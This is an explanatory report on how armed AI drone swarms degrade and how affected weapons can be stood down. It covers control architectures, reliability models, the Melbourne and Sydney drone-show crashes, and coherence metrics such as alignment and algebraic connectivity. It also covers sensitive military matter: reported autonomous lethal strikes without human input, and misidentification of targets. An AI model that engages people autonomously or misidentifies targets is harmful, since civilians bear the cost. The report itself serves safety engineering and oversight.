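# Detecting degradation in military AI swarms and disengaging the affected weapons

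## What is a military AI swarm, and what counts as degradation?

A military AI swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles or munitions that coordinate through software and that one or a few operators command as a group. The members may be aircraft, boats, ground vehicles or a mixture, and some may carry only sensors while others carry weapons. Armies want swarms partly because drones take so many people to run. Even a small drone can need up to six, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. If the drones divide the work among themselves, one person can direct many of them. But that person then sees and decides little of what each member does, and a fault can go unnoticed for some time. An armed swarm therefore needs a way to detect faults and to stop the affected weapons without creating a worse danger.

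### Swarms, salvos and light shows

There is no agreed definition of a swarm. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, gives a working definition of a swarm as a system of several robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a goal collectively. Some experts accept two robots as a swarm, while others require at least 40. Whether the robots exchange information and change what they do because of it probably matters more than how many there are.

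Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, has a name for the alternative, "drones en masse". There, people coordinate everything the drones do, either live or by programming them beforehand. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an essay from a Ukrainian defence outlet, draws the same line: a hundred drones on pre-programmed routes are a large salvo, while a hundred that redistribute targets after losses come much closer to a swarm. (Swarming is also an old tactic, striking from all directions at once. Mongol horse archers did it, and a drone swarm may or may not.)

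Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, which Kallenborn counts as a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli do not, because an external computer commanded each drone and the drones made no decisions of their own. Their view is more useful for finding faults. If one drone drops out of a pre-programmed show, the picture is missing a dot, but the other drones fly on as before. In a swarm, the other drones react by closing the gap or taking over the lost drone's task, and that reaction can itself go wrong.

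Coherence is the usual word for the degree to which a swarm's members move, communicate, share information and divide tasks as one group. A light show lacks the coherence of a swarm, however tidy it looks.

### Three ways to organise control

In the simplest arrangement, a central station outside the group collects every member's reports and sends each member its task. If a member fails, the station can give its work to another. If one link fails, that member loses contact with the station. If the station fails, every member stops receiving orders at once. Kallenborn adds that a central hub reduces range and responsiveness and gives the enemy an obvious target. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli doubt that a group still counts as a swarm when human operators do the central station's work, though many practical systems are close to this arrangement.

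In a second arrangement, the controller is a member of the swarm and passes tasks to the others. An attack on this leader could cripple the whole swarm, so designers can arrange for another member to take over, such as the one with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest. This only works if the surviving members have the equipment to lead. A broken link to the leader can cause more trouble than the leader's destruction, because members that have lost contact may appoint a second leader while the first is still giving orders. Some designs use several "squad leaders" instead. These designs handle disrupted communications better, but orders take longer to get through as the group grows.

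In a fully distributed swarm, the operator broadcasts a goal to every member, and each works out its own part. Members may vote, bid for tasks in a kind of auction, or watch their neighbours as fish in a school do. Losing any one member does not stop the swarm, but when communication links fail, it can split into separate groups that each act on their own picture of the situation. The operator also cannot always predict which member will do what. This makes faults harder to detect, because it is hard to identify a movement as abnormal without knowing what the normal one would have been.

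Drones can also be linked by sight. The Straits Times describes a Russian attack drone, the V2U, whose wing colour sets its place in a queue of targets. If a drone sees the one ahead of it miss, it takes over that target. A drone that has only lost sight of the one ahead may act out of turn and cause the drones behind it to do the same.

Real swarms are likely to mix these arrangements, for instance by following a leader on the route and sharing data by consensus.

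### Where military swarms stand in 2026

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote in 2020 that robotic swarms were not yet operational. Swarms have since been used in combat, but only on a small scale, and most of what armies have shown in public is demonstrations.

An older experiment used larger numbers of machines. In November 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA held the last of six field trials of its OFFSET programme at a training site at Fort Campbell. Two contractors fielded more than 300 platforms in total, a mixture of small aircraft and backpack-sized rovers, and ran virtual members alongside the physical ones, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). The goal was to let infantry units use more than 250 drones in cities, as Steinquest (2021) reported for the US Army in *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*.

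The British Army's current test bed has eight aircraft and is being tested for forward tasks such as reconnaissance. Dstl, the defence ministry's science laboratory, announced in September 2026 that soldiers had completed eight weeks of experiments with it and that more trials would run into 2027. Janes dates one eight-vehicle test to 28 April. In a related trial on Salisbury Plain, Australian, British and American soldiers programmed swarms that picked out targets in woodland by themselves, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). This is a sensing task, separate from attacking the targets.

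Recent American work shows the same division. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, which draws on DARPA's own account, reports that four DARPA ground vehicles hunted simulated enemies as a team at Fort Knox in October 2026, and that a human had to approve any engagement. The US Army went further on 12 November at the Grafenwöhr range in Germany, where it launched a group of attack drones that made a coordinated autonomous strike on a designated target, according to a Bulgarian news report, Dir.bg's *Армията на САЩ показа как може да изстрелва рояци от дронове*. The Pentagon is also running a competition worth up to $100 million for software that would let one operator control a mixed fleet. It plans to publish the results when the contest ends, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*.

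Most of the evidence of combat use comes from Ukraine. In blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026), the head of the software company Swarmer says its technology has been in combat there since April 2024 and that people choose the targets. A typical group has one scout and two bombers. Once the scout has found the target, the software determines which bomber strikes and when, according to Ukrainian News' *Ukraine uses dozens of drones controlled by artificial intelligence on front*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. In May 2026 the director of Ukraine's defence AI centre said drone swarms were still being tested, and in August Militarnyi judged that neither side had them at scale.

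Some systems that officials announce as group control also fall short of being swarms. In November 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described a system for supply flights in which the operator marks an area, the software plans routes that avoid collisions, and the operator flies each aircraft by hand for the final minutes. One battalion doubled its monthly deliveries, according to UNN's *Group control of drones has allowed the delivery of supplies*. By the definitions above, the system looks more like a central station with many aircraft.

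Russian claims go further. According to a defence ministry journal cited in TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses*, autonomous groups of 20 to 30 Geran-2 drones overloaded Ukrainian air defences by 300–400% in February 2026. Militarnyi counters that individual drones in these raids generally follow assigned routes, and that there is no public evidence of large raids reorganising in flight. Both outlets have a side in the war, but a percentage from the ministry's own journal is weak evidence for so large a claim.

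Coordination and autonomous attack are different properties, though reports often conflate them. The Fort Knox vehicles coordinated but could not attack without permission, and a lone munition can select its own target without coordinating with anything. The main public claim that a swarm has done both in combat comes from one Ukrainian drone developer, who says that ten drones cut their links near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and killed Russian soldiers with no human input. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

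### Four things that can degrade

Degradation is a partial loss of intended function, in one member of the swarm or in the swarm as a whole. The US directive on autonomous weapons classifies it as a form of failure. Degradation can affect hardware, communication and navigation, coordination, or target recognition.

An invented example helps distinguish these. Ten small aircraft are searching 20 square kilometres of valley for military trucks. Seven carry only cameras. Members 8, 9 and 10 are munitions, each with a camera and a warhead. Control is fully distributed, each member starts with two square kilometres to search, and an operator must approve every strike.

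*Hardware.* Member 4's battery weakens in the cold and the aircraft returns early. The other nine divide the search area again, taking about 2.2 square kilometres each, so the search lasts roughly 11% longer. Engineers call this self-healing and want it in a swarm, but it also hides the loss. If two more aircraft drop out, the search takes 43% longer than planned, yet the group may look as orderly on the operator's screen as it did at the start.

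*Communication and navigation.* Member 7 passes behind a ridge, where satellite signals are weak. Its position estimate drifts by 80 metres, and its messages arrive ten seconds late. It then reports a truck 80 metres from the truck's actual location. Member 3 detects the same truck and reports the correct location, so the shared map shows two trucks.

*Coordination.* All radio links across the ridge fail for one minute, leaving six members on one side and four on the other. Each side holds its own auction for the job of inspecting the truck, so two members go, and a strip of the valley that one of them should have searched is left uncovered. Every aircraft would still pass a check of its own health. The fault is in how they divide the work, so a monitor (a component that watches the swarm and reports when behaviour leaves set limits) can find it only by comparing members.

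*Target recognition.* The developers trained the recognition software mostly on pictures taken at midday. When the sun gets low and dust rises from the road, the software begins to label farm tractors with trailers as military trucks, even though the batteries and links are working normally and coherence is excellent. Because all ten members run the same software, a second member that checks a tractor tends to repeat the mistake, and the swarm then reports the tractor with more confidence. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or defect disables or misleads many members at once.

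The last of the four cases is the most worrying because it leads most directly to an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that nobody in command meant to target. The operator's approval gives some protection if the picture is clear enough to show a tractor. The British approach is to keep updating the system's ability to recognise targets. Dstl has built a kit, now with three Army units, that can adapt to new targets and changed conditions within 24 hours, according to the UK government's *Developing drone technology for future warfare*. That may be too slow when dust on a road can change the conditions in minutes.

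The four kinds can also overlap. Member 7's bad position was a navigation fault, and it became a coordination fault as soon as the other members planned around a truck that was not there.

### Failing safe, failing operational and degrading gracefully

A fail-safe design is one in which a failure leads to a state with an acceptably low risk of harm. For example, a munition that loses contact might lock its warhead, fly to open ground and land. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that in a 2017 Chinese light show of 1,108 drones, units that fell out of step with the group reportedly landed by themselves. A light-show drone poses little risk once it has landed, but the risk from a drone carrying explosives depends on where it lands and who finds it.

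A fail-operational design keeps performing its function after a failure. If Member 7 could also navigate by matching its camera's view to a stored map, it could lose the satellite signal and continue the search with little error.

Graceful degradation means that performance falls in steps, roughly in proportion to what the system has lost, rather than collapsing suddenly. The nine aircraft that covered for Member 4 were degrading gracefully. A swarm that stopped striking but kept searching would also be degrading gracefully. Simple automatic responses like these do not need an advanced swarm. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that it is not technically hard to make an ordinary salvo re-route or return when it meets electronic warfare.

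One aircraft can combine these designs. Its flight controls can be fail-operational, so that it does not fall on anyone, while its weapon is fail-safe and locks at the first serious doubt. The distinction matters because swarms are usually judged by their resilience, which Ekelhof and Persi Paoli define as the ability to continue the assigned mission in degrading conditions. That ability is useful in a search, but it is dangerous in a swarm that has started to mistake tractors for trucks.

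A stand-down is the decision to stop some or all members from using force, and disengagement is the set of actions that carry it out, from blocking weapon release to landing or destroying the aircraft. If Member 9, one of the three munitions, develops the position error, the operator can disengage it alone. If the ridge cuts off a group of four that includes munitions, it makes sense to stand down the whole subgroup, since its members may be acting on a stale map. With the recognition fault, all three munitions need to stand down together. Handing the strike from one to another would not help, because the replacement runs the same software and would classify the truck the same way.

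## How do swarms fail in practice?

Swarms cope well when a few members stop working completely. They cope less well with members that are still partly working, and extra members give almost no protection against a fault that reaches all of them together. People often assume that a swarm is robust because plenty of members remain if one fails. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, pointed out that researchers made this claim much more often than they tested it, and tests since then support it only in part.

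### Why a half-working robot can do more harm than a dead one

Winfield and Nembrini studied a swarm of wheeled laboratory robots that had to find and surround a beacon. The swarm had no leader, and no robot had data on its own position. Each robot regularly broadcast its presence and a list of its neighbours over short-range radio. If a robot lost contact with a neighbour, and few of its other neighbours were still in contact with that one, the robot turned back, on the assumption that it was drifting out of the swarm. This rule was enough to keep the group together.

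They then used failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering method in which engineers list every fault and work out its effect on each behaviour of the system. Six faults (in the motors, radio, collision sensors, beacon sensor or control software, or a total loss of power) and five group behaviours gave 30 combinations. Fifteen had no effect on the swarm, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious effect.

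All six serious cases involved a robot that could not move but was still transmitting. Its neighbours receive its signal but begin to lose contact when they set off towards the beacon, so they turn back, and the broken robot acts as an anchor. A robot with no power sends nothing, and the others drive round it like any other obstacle. Winfield and Nembrini therefore ranked total failure as the least serious of the six faults.

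That ranking is based on harm to the task, and it would look different for weapons. A robot with a dead radio wanders off at random. This fault ranks as minor because the rest of the swarm carries on without the robot, but it would be one of the worst on the list if the robot were carrying a warhead.

*On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Bjerknes and Winfield, 2013) timed the anchoring effect in a group of ten e-pucks, which are small wheeled research robots. The robots moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. No robot could tell the beacon's direction by itself, and the group needed at least five to make progress. The experimenters disabled one or two robots during a run and measured how long the others took to get clear of them, with ten runs for each case.

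| Fault | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| Baseline, if the failed robot caused no delay | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with failed motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with failed motors only | 1,279 seconds, in the six runs that succeeded |

In the other four runs with two failed motors, the swarm never got away from the two broken robots. Even in the successful runs, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with them.

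Over ten runs, this same fault stopped the swarm 40% of the time. Winfield (2008) had earlier described a filmed run with the fault as a demonstration of very high fault tolerance, because the eight working robots eventually pulled free, but one successful run is weak evidence of how well a swarm tolerates a fault.

A fair test of fault tolerance, used in *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023), compares a swarm containing failed members with a smaller swarm that never had them. The first swarm tolerates the fault if it does better, which can happen when the failed members still help, for example by passing on sensor readings. If the smaller swarm does better, removing the failed members would help the group. The e-pucks with failed motors do badly on this test because eight healthy robots would normally travel faster than a group of ten in which two have failed.

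Something similar can happen wherever members rely on one another's reports, though aircraft will not anchor each other in exactly this way, because that effect comes from the rule that held these robots together. Suppose Member 4 in the valley search loses its camera but keeps bidding for areas to search. It wins strips it cannot see, and the others leave those strips alone. If it had crashed, the others would have divided its share between them.

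### How reliability changes with size

Winfield and Nembrini also tried to put a number on the reliability of a whole swarm. Let *a* be the probability that a robot becomes an anchor and *d* the probability that it dies completely. If a single anchor is enough to stop the swarm, and the swarm also fails when every robot is dead, the reliability of a swarm of *N* robots is:

R = (1 − a)ᴺ − dᴺ

Adding robots makes it less likely that all of them will fail completely, but more likely that at least one will become an anchor. If each robot has a 0.1 probability of failing completely (*d*) and a 0.001 probability of becoming an anchor (*a*), reliability is highest at between three and four robots. At 100 robots, it falls to about 90%. The formula underestimates reliability because a swarm can sometimes drag itself free of an anchor, and Winfield and Nembrini clearly warned readers about using it.

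Bjerknes and Winfield's later model, which allows for recovery, treats the swarm as a "k-out-of-N" system, one that works as long as at least *k* of its *N* members do. From the trials they estimated that a swarm can recover if no more than 10% of its robots have failed. They also found that a swarm's speed is inversely proportional to the square root of *N*, while its width is proportional to the square root of *N*. A larger swarm therefore moves more slowly and has further to go to leave a broken robot behind, so recovery time is proportional to *N*, at about 88 seconds per robot.

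The failure rate comes from an earlier study of 13 robots of other makes, which ran for eight hours on average between failures. Ten robots need about 15 minutes to get clear of a broken one, and another failure is unlikely in that time. Forty robots need about 59 minutes, during which four or five of them will typically fail. The swarm can tolerate only four failures, so its reliability is about 50%. If the robots averaged 24 hours between failures instead of eight, the largest swarm with 90% reliability would grow from 20 robots to 70.

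The tests used only ten robots, so the model's results for larger swarms are extrapolation. The model describes "team work", in which members need each other to do the job at all. In parallel work, any member could do the job alone, and more members just finish it sooner. Searching a valley is mostly parallel work. The Ukrainian groups of one scout and two bombers are closer to team work, because if the scout fails, the bombers may have no target.

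Neither model allows robot quality to vary with the number of robots, though buying more robots on the same budget usually means buying cheaper ones. *Split over n resource sharing problem* (2026) simulates swarms in which each robot's chance of failing rises with the size of the group, starting from zero for a robot working alone. This rise is an unmeasured assumption, but if it is roughly right, large swarms of cheap drones are less reliable than the standard formulas suggest.

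### Permanent, gradual and intermittent faults

A permanent fault, such as a burnt-out motor, stays until someone repairs it. A gradual fault gets worse over time, as when dirt builds up on a motor or a lens. An intermittent fault comes and goes, like a radio link that drops whenever an aircraft passes behind a ridge. Intermittent faults are hard to detect because the swarm member may pass every check made between failures.

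Most swarm experiments introduce a fault suddenly and leave it in place. O'Keeffe (2025) argues in *Anticipating Degradation* that this leaves out one of the most common causes of robot failure, the gradual wear of motors and sensors. Wear also makes faultiness a matter of degree, because every robot in the field is partly worn.

O'Keeffe simulated groups of 5, 10 and 20 wheeled robots that collected items in a 10-by-10-metre arena and carried them to a base. In one version, the robots always knew their position. In the other, they had no satellite navigation, and each had to stay linked to the base through a chain of other robots or stop and wait. The arena was either open or split by three corridors two metres wide. During each 15-minute run, the motors or sensors of 20%, 40% or 60% of the robots wore out over about five minutes. O'Keeffe ran each combination ten times and took the median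 number of items per robot.

In the open arena, with positions known, output fell roughly in line with the number of worn robots. When all ten robots were healthy, they collected ten items each. When some had worn motors, those robots collected only one item each, but the healthy ones still collected between nine and eleven.

With both the corridors and the chain, ten healthy robots collected four items each, but when two of the ten had worn motors, the other eight collected none. Broken robots blocked the corridors, and robots that depended on a broken link could not move. A larger swarm did help here. In a group of 20, the healthy robots normally collected five items each, and they still collected four when 60% of the group had worn motors. Worn sensors hurt the larger group more than worn motors did, cutting the healthy robots' collection from five items each to two when 60% of the group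 was affected.

Medians of ten runs are noisy, and some results are the opposite of what one would expect. In the corridors, ten robots did slightly better with four worn motors than with two. Some failures helped, because a robot that broke down outside a corridor reduced the traffic inside it. These results suggest that the effect of a fault depends heavily on what relies on the faulty robot and what it is blocking.

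O'Keeffe also compared shutting worn robots down where they stood with sending them back to base while they could still move. In both cases a fresh robot took over. Robots that shut down became obstacles, and others that slowed to get round them often broke down in the same place, so the obstacle grew. With a realistic fault detector, ten robots in the open arena with known positions collected 110% more when worn robots returned to base than when they shut down. This overstates the benefit of returning, because the detector raised its alarms too early for the shutdown policy. Compared with shutdown under perfect, well-timed detection, returning to base usually changed the amount collected by only a few per cent, though results ranged from 16% worse to 50% better, excluding one case with too few robots for the chain to work. Aircraft that land will not block a corridor in the air, so the result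 matters most for ground vehicles and boats.

A swarm can fail suddenly even when its members wear out gradually. *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2023) describes a simulation of five tunnelling robots that needed only one member with good sensors to keep track of the group's position. Worn sensors on some of the robots therefore made little difference to the digging, but when all five had worn sensors, the swarm lost track of its position completely. Robots of the same age that work in the same dust are likely to wear out at about the same time.

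### Failures that hit every member at once

Most arguments for the robustness of swarms assume that members fail independently, and their conclusions depend heavily on that assumption. Suppose a swarm has ten aircraft, each with an independent 10% chance of failing, and the mission needs seven. The mission succeeds if no more than three fail. The chances of exactly zero, one, two and three failures are 34.9%, 38.7%, 19.4% and 5.7%, so the mission has a 98.7% chance of success, even though each aircraft has only a 90% chance of working.

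Adding a 5% chance of an event that disables all ten members lowers the probability of success to 0.95 × 0.987, or about 93.8%, because the mission now succeeds only if that event does not happen and at least seven members survive their own faults. The chance of failure rises from 1.3% to 6.2%, almost five times as high.

Adding more aircraft barely helps. If a swarm has 20 members and needs 14, the chance that enough of them still work would be 99.8% with independent faults alone, but the shared event lowers it to 94.8%. That chance cannot exceed 95%, however many members the swarm has.

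A fully distributed swarm has no hub to destroy, and in that sense Winfield and Nembrini were right that it has no common-mode failure point (their term for a common-cause weakness). But their robots were identical, and their analysis covered only random faults in a small part of the swarm, which they put at under 5%. They treated design errors as a separate, harder problem.

Identical members share their design errors, as with the recognition software that mistook tractors for trucks or a bad software update that reaches the whole fleet. Aircraft flying close together also depend for navigation on the same satellites and often on the same ground transmitter, so interference in the area can mislead many of them at once.

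Counting working members also misses the most dangerous version of this failure. By the calculation above, the swarm in the tractor example is fully functional.

Drone shows provide some of the best public records of common-cause failures. At a 2024 holiday show in Orlando, the drones shared faulty settings. US investigators found that the whole flight area was set 59 feet too far towards the spectators, and that the pilot had not updated the geofence, the virtual boundary drones must stay inside. One drone hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

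The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm*, describes how wind caused a drone show in Melbourne to fail in July 2023. The pilot launched 500 identical drones, each with a wind limit of 15.6 knots. Fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, 45 were out of position, and another 78 left their positions over the next half minute. The group then moved automatically towards the show area, where the wind was more than twice the limit. The drones were meant to fly as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding each other, so they began to collide.

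The pilot ordered the swarm to hold its position. His first command failed because he had not selected any aircraft, and the second reached only the drones still connected. Less than a minute later, the control station lost almost 400 drones within 20 seconds. In all, 427 of the 500 ended up in the harbour, many because their fail-safe modes had brought them down. The wind speed had been on the pilot's screen throughout, but he did not know that the software displayed it, and the software gave no warning when the wind exceeded the limit.

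### The Sydney drone show of May 2026

At 7.30 pm on 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones took off over Cockle Bay in Sydney Harbour for Star-Bound, a display at the Vivid Sydney festival. A harbour worker quoted in Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay* said everything looked normal until just after the first image, when drones on the southern side began dropping into the water. From there it was "a cascading failure". Videos show a double helix losing its shape as drones fall out of it.

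SkyMagic, the British company that ran the show, blamed an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency", according to SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*. The company said the change made the drones' positions less accurate, so a number of them started a fail-safe landing. Those that reached the geofence switched off their motors and fell into the water, as designed. The company had seen no such problem in testing, rehearsal or the checks just before take-off.

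The pilots then sent a stop command that made the rest of the fleet hover. Once they judged the fleet stable, they ordered the unaffected drones home, according to the company statement in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*. A witness quoted by Tomlin (2026), in *Drone Shows Look Simple. They Are Not*, saw the drones flash green, blue, red and white and hover for about five minutes before they flew back. About 100 of the 1,000 drones were reportedly carrying pyrotechnics.

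The show lost 89 drones. Cove (2026), in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*, reports that 83 went into the harbour and six came down on land or structures, including a bridge. Nobody was hurt. The festival and SkyMagic said that, as far as they knew, no drone had left the safety zone. The harbour worker disagreed, saying that drones had come down within metres of people he was with. The festival cancelled two nights of shows, then all the rest, and replaced them with fireworks.

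The cause is still uncertain. The day after the accident, SkyMagic considered foul play unlikely, and later that week it was investigating "outside interference", which could be accidental or deliberate. The ATSB (2026) opened an investigation, listed the accident as both a collision and a data-link problem, and planned to finish its report in the last quarter of the year. No final report had appeared by early December 2026, so the radio explanation still depends on the account of the company that flew the drones.

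If that explanation is right, the Sydney failure was an intermittent fault with a common cause. That would explain why the pre-flight checks found nothing, since the signal changed only after take-off. The interference may also have weakened the geofence just when the drones needed it, because a drone must know its position to tell when it has reached the boundary. The stop command still worked for most of the fleet, and the show lost about 9% of its drones, compared with 85% in Melbourne.

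All this applies fairly directly to armed swarms, which also depend on shared signals and may have fail-safe modes that start in many members at once. But light shows are much easier to handle in other ways. Their drones carry no warheads and fly over an area that organisers have tried to clear, so coming down at once is usually an acceptable response. They also don't pick targets, and normally nobody is trying to disrupt them.

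Show drones also do not coordinate with one another, so the Sydney case provides no evidence about how a swarm behaves when its members have conflicting maps or task assignments. Faults are easier to detect in a show because every drone has a planned position at every moment. The Melbourne software could flag any drone more than 0.8 metres from that position, but a distributed swarm has no such plan to check against.

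## How can a loss of coherence be measured?

A distributed swarm has no planned positions to check against, so a monitor has to judge the group by other quantities. Researchers have at least one measure for each part of coherence (movement, communication, shared information and the division of tasks). A hypothetical group of six aircraft can illustrate these measures. The aircraft fly at the corners of a regular hexagon with sides of 100 metres, and each exchanges messages only with the two next to it, so the network is a ring.

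### Movement: alignment and spacing

Alignment, also known as polarisation, is the length of the group's average heading. To calculate it, draw each member's heading as an arrow of length 1 (u₁, u₂ and so on), add the arrows together, and divide the length of the result by the number of members, N:

A = |u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N| / N

If all six aircraft fly north, the alignment is 1. If five fly north and one flies east, the arrows add up to 5 units north and 1 unit east. The length of that sum is √(5² + 1²), or about 5.10, and dividing by 6 gives an alignment of 0.85.

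In a small group, random headings still give an average alignment score above zero. The average is roughly ½√(π/N), which is 0.36 for six aircraft and 0.28 for ten. Some orderly movements, however, score zero. If six aircraft circle a point, evenly spaced, their headings cancel out.

Alignment also does not depend on where the members are. *Self-Healing Coordination in Cognitive Swarm Agents with Bloch-Type Perceptual Memory* (2026) points out that separate groups flying in parallel can score highly, so it also measures whether each member's neighbours share a heading.

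Real aircraft show the same problem. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues, 2025) describes tests near Bordeaux in which ten 500-gram quadcopters flew outdoors and another drone approached them as an intruder. When the alignment rules were strong, the group split into a higher and a lower layer as the intruder approached, and alignment stayed high. At a weaker setting, the whole group turned away from a head-on approach. Alignment dropped sharply during the turn and recovered within five or six seconds. A monitor that used alignment alone would have missed the split and flagged the successful turn as a loss of coherence.

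The quadcopters reported their positions only once a second, which was too infrequent to calculate these measures accurately, so the team reconstructed more detailed tracks from the flight logs afterwards. A monitor working during the flight would need more frequent position reports, or its results would be less accurate.

Spread is usually the root-mean-square distance of the members from the group's centre, which is the square root of their average squared distance. Spacing is the average distance from each member to its nearest neighbour. *Distributed Predictive Flocking for a Swarm of Miniature Vibration-Driven Robots* (2026) uses spacing alongside alignment. In the hexagon, spread and spacing are both 100 metres.

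Suppose the six aircraft are flying north and three pass on each side of a hill, so that the two halves end up 400 metres further apart. The spread rises to 277 metres, but alignment is still 1, and spacing is still 100 metres because every aircraft has the same neighbour beside it as before.

A mission can also require a wide spread. *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) describes loosely coordinated aircraft that work well partly because they spread out, and that routinely lose links. The ten aircraft searching the valley in the earlier example work this way.

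### Communication: connectivity and message age

Counting the working links gives only a rough idea of how well a network holds together, because some links matter more than others. A better measure comes from a table of numbers, the graph Laplacian. It has one row and one column for each member. The diagonal holds each member's number of links, and there is a −1 wherever two members share a link. For the ring of six it is:

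```
 2  -1   0   0   0  -1
-1   2  -1   0   0   0
 0  -1   2  -1   0   0
 0   0  -1   2  -1   0
 0   0   0  -1   2  -1
-1   0   0   0  -1   2
```

A number λ is an eigenvalue of such a table if multiplying the table by some list of numbers, not all zero, gives the same list scaled by λ. The smallest eigenvalue of a Laplacian is always 0. The second-smallest, λ₂, is called the algebraic connectivity. As *Connectivity Maintenance and Recovery for Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (2025) explains, it is 0 if the network has split and is larger when the network is better connected.

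The reason can be explained without matrix algebra. Each member can be given any number, as long as the numbers add up to zero and are not all zero. The calculation squares the difference between the numbers at the two ends of each link and adds up these squares. It then divides the total by the sum of the squares of the members' own numbers. λ₂ is the lowest result that any choice of numbers can produce.

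For the ring, one of the best choices is 1, ½, −½, −1, −½, ½. Both sums are 3, so λ₂ is 1. If the link between Members 6 and 1 breaks, the ring becomes a line, and λ₂ falls to 2 − √3, or about 0.27. If the link between Members 3 and 4 also breaks, the group splits into two halves. Giving each member of one half the number 1 and each member of the other −1 leaves no difference across any remaining link, so λ₂ is 0.

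The fall from 1 to 0.27 is a useful warning because every aircraft can still reach every other at that point. If each link is given less weight as the distance between its members grows, λ₂ starts to fall before any link breaks.

λ₂ is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the group, however. An undamaged ring of 12 also has a λ₂ of 0.27. λ₂ also does not directly give the number of links that must break to split the network, which is two for a ring and one for a line. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) treats that number as a separate property. A λ₂ of 0 could mean that one aircraft has lost contact or that half of them have.

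A link can also exist while few messages get through it. Message age measures how old the latest received update is. Suppose each of the six aircraft passes on what it knows once a second. In the ring, information from the furthest aircraft takes three seconds to arrive. Once the ring has become a line, information takes five seconds to travel from one end to the other, during which an aircraft flying at 20 metres per second moves 100 metres.

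How much a message's age matters depends on how quickly its subject changes. A minute-old report may be fine for a parked truck but is nearly useless for a moving one. *Reliability- and Connectivity-Constrained Age-of-Information Optimization for UAV Swarm IoT Data Collection* (2026) therefore gives priority to fresh updates from the sources that change fastest. The operator's picture also gets old. In a simulation of 15 patrolling robots, *Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness* (2026) found that limited bandwidth increased the delay in the base station's picture by 10–15%.

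The share of messages lost is a poor substitute for either measure, because swarms differ widely in how much loss they can tolerate. *Interplay of sync and swarm* (2025), a review of models in which members synchronise as they move, describes a model swarm that still formed its patterns with more than 90% of messages lost. Its members repeated their exchanges so often that a few successes were enough. Swarms can usually tolerate less loss when dividing up tasks.

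### Information and tasks: disagreement and conflicting assignments

Members can also compare their estimates of the same quantity. Their disagreement is the root-mean-square distance of those estimates from the average. Suppose five of the six aircraft place a truck correctly and the sixth places it 80 metres too far east. The average moves 13 metres east, and the disagreement is about 30 metres. If all six make the same 80-metre error, the disagreement is zero.

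For tasks, a monitor can count how many have two owners and how many have none. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, tested this in simulation with four robots that had to share out ten targets. Before moving, the robots exchanged messages until they had settled on a plan or used up 500 rounds. A valid plan gave every target to exactly one robot. With no message loss, all five methods tested produced a valid plan in at least 97 of 100 trials. When half the messages were lost, the results spread widely:

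| Method | Trials that reached a valid plan | Trials in which the plan stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| HIPC (robots predict each other's plans) | 100 | 100 |
| DMCHBA (each robot works out the whole plan) | 100 | 100 |
| ACBBA (auction) | 35 | 9 |
| PI (robots trade tasks to shorten routes) | 18 | 3 |
| DGA (robots evolve whole-team plans) | 5 | 4 |

The perfect scores should be interpreted with caution because all four robots started with identical information about the targets and each other, and the DMCHBA robots sent no messages about the plan that could be lost. Aircraft with different maps would not have the advantage of identical information. Most of the valid plans in the auction results did not last, which suggests that a single check for conflicts is too weak.

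In separate trials, the robots moved and some messages were lost. When the aim was to keep total travel low, they made between 1.2 and 3.4 unnecessary visits per ten-target mission, depending on the method. A second visit to a target wastes time in reconnaissance, but with munitions it could mean a second strike.

Another measure, how often tasks are reassigned, can mislead because a drop can mean either that the swarm has settled or that its members have stopped receiving each other's messages. In *CC-OPI* (2026), a simulation of ten aircraft with 30 tasks, losing 10% of messages cut the typical number of reassignments under one auction method from 660 to 113, and the results improved slightly.

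### Estimating group measures without a central station

A central station that receives data from every member can calculate all of these measures directly. In a distributed swarm, the members have to calculate them by exchanging messages with their neighbours, and for many measures this means finding an average. Alignment requires only two averages, one of the northward components of the headings and one of the eastward components. With five aircraft flying north and one flying east, these averages are 5/6 and 1/6, which again gives an alignment of 0.85.

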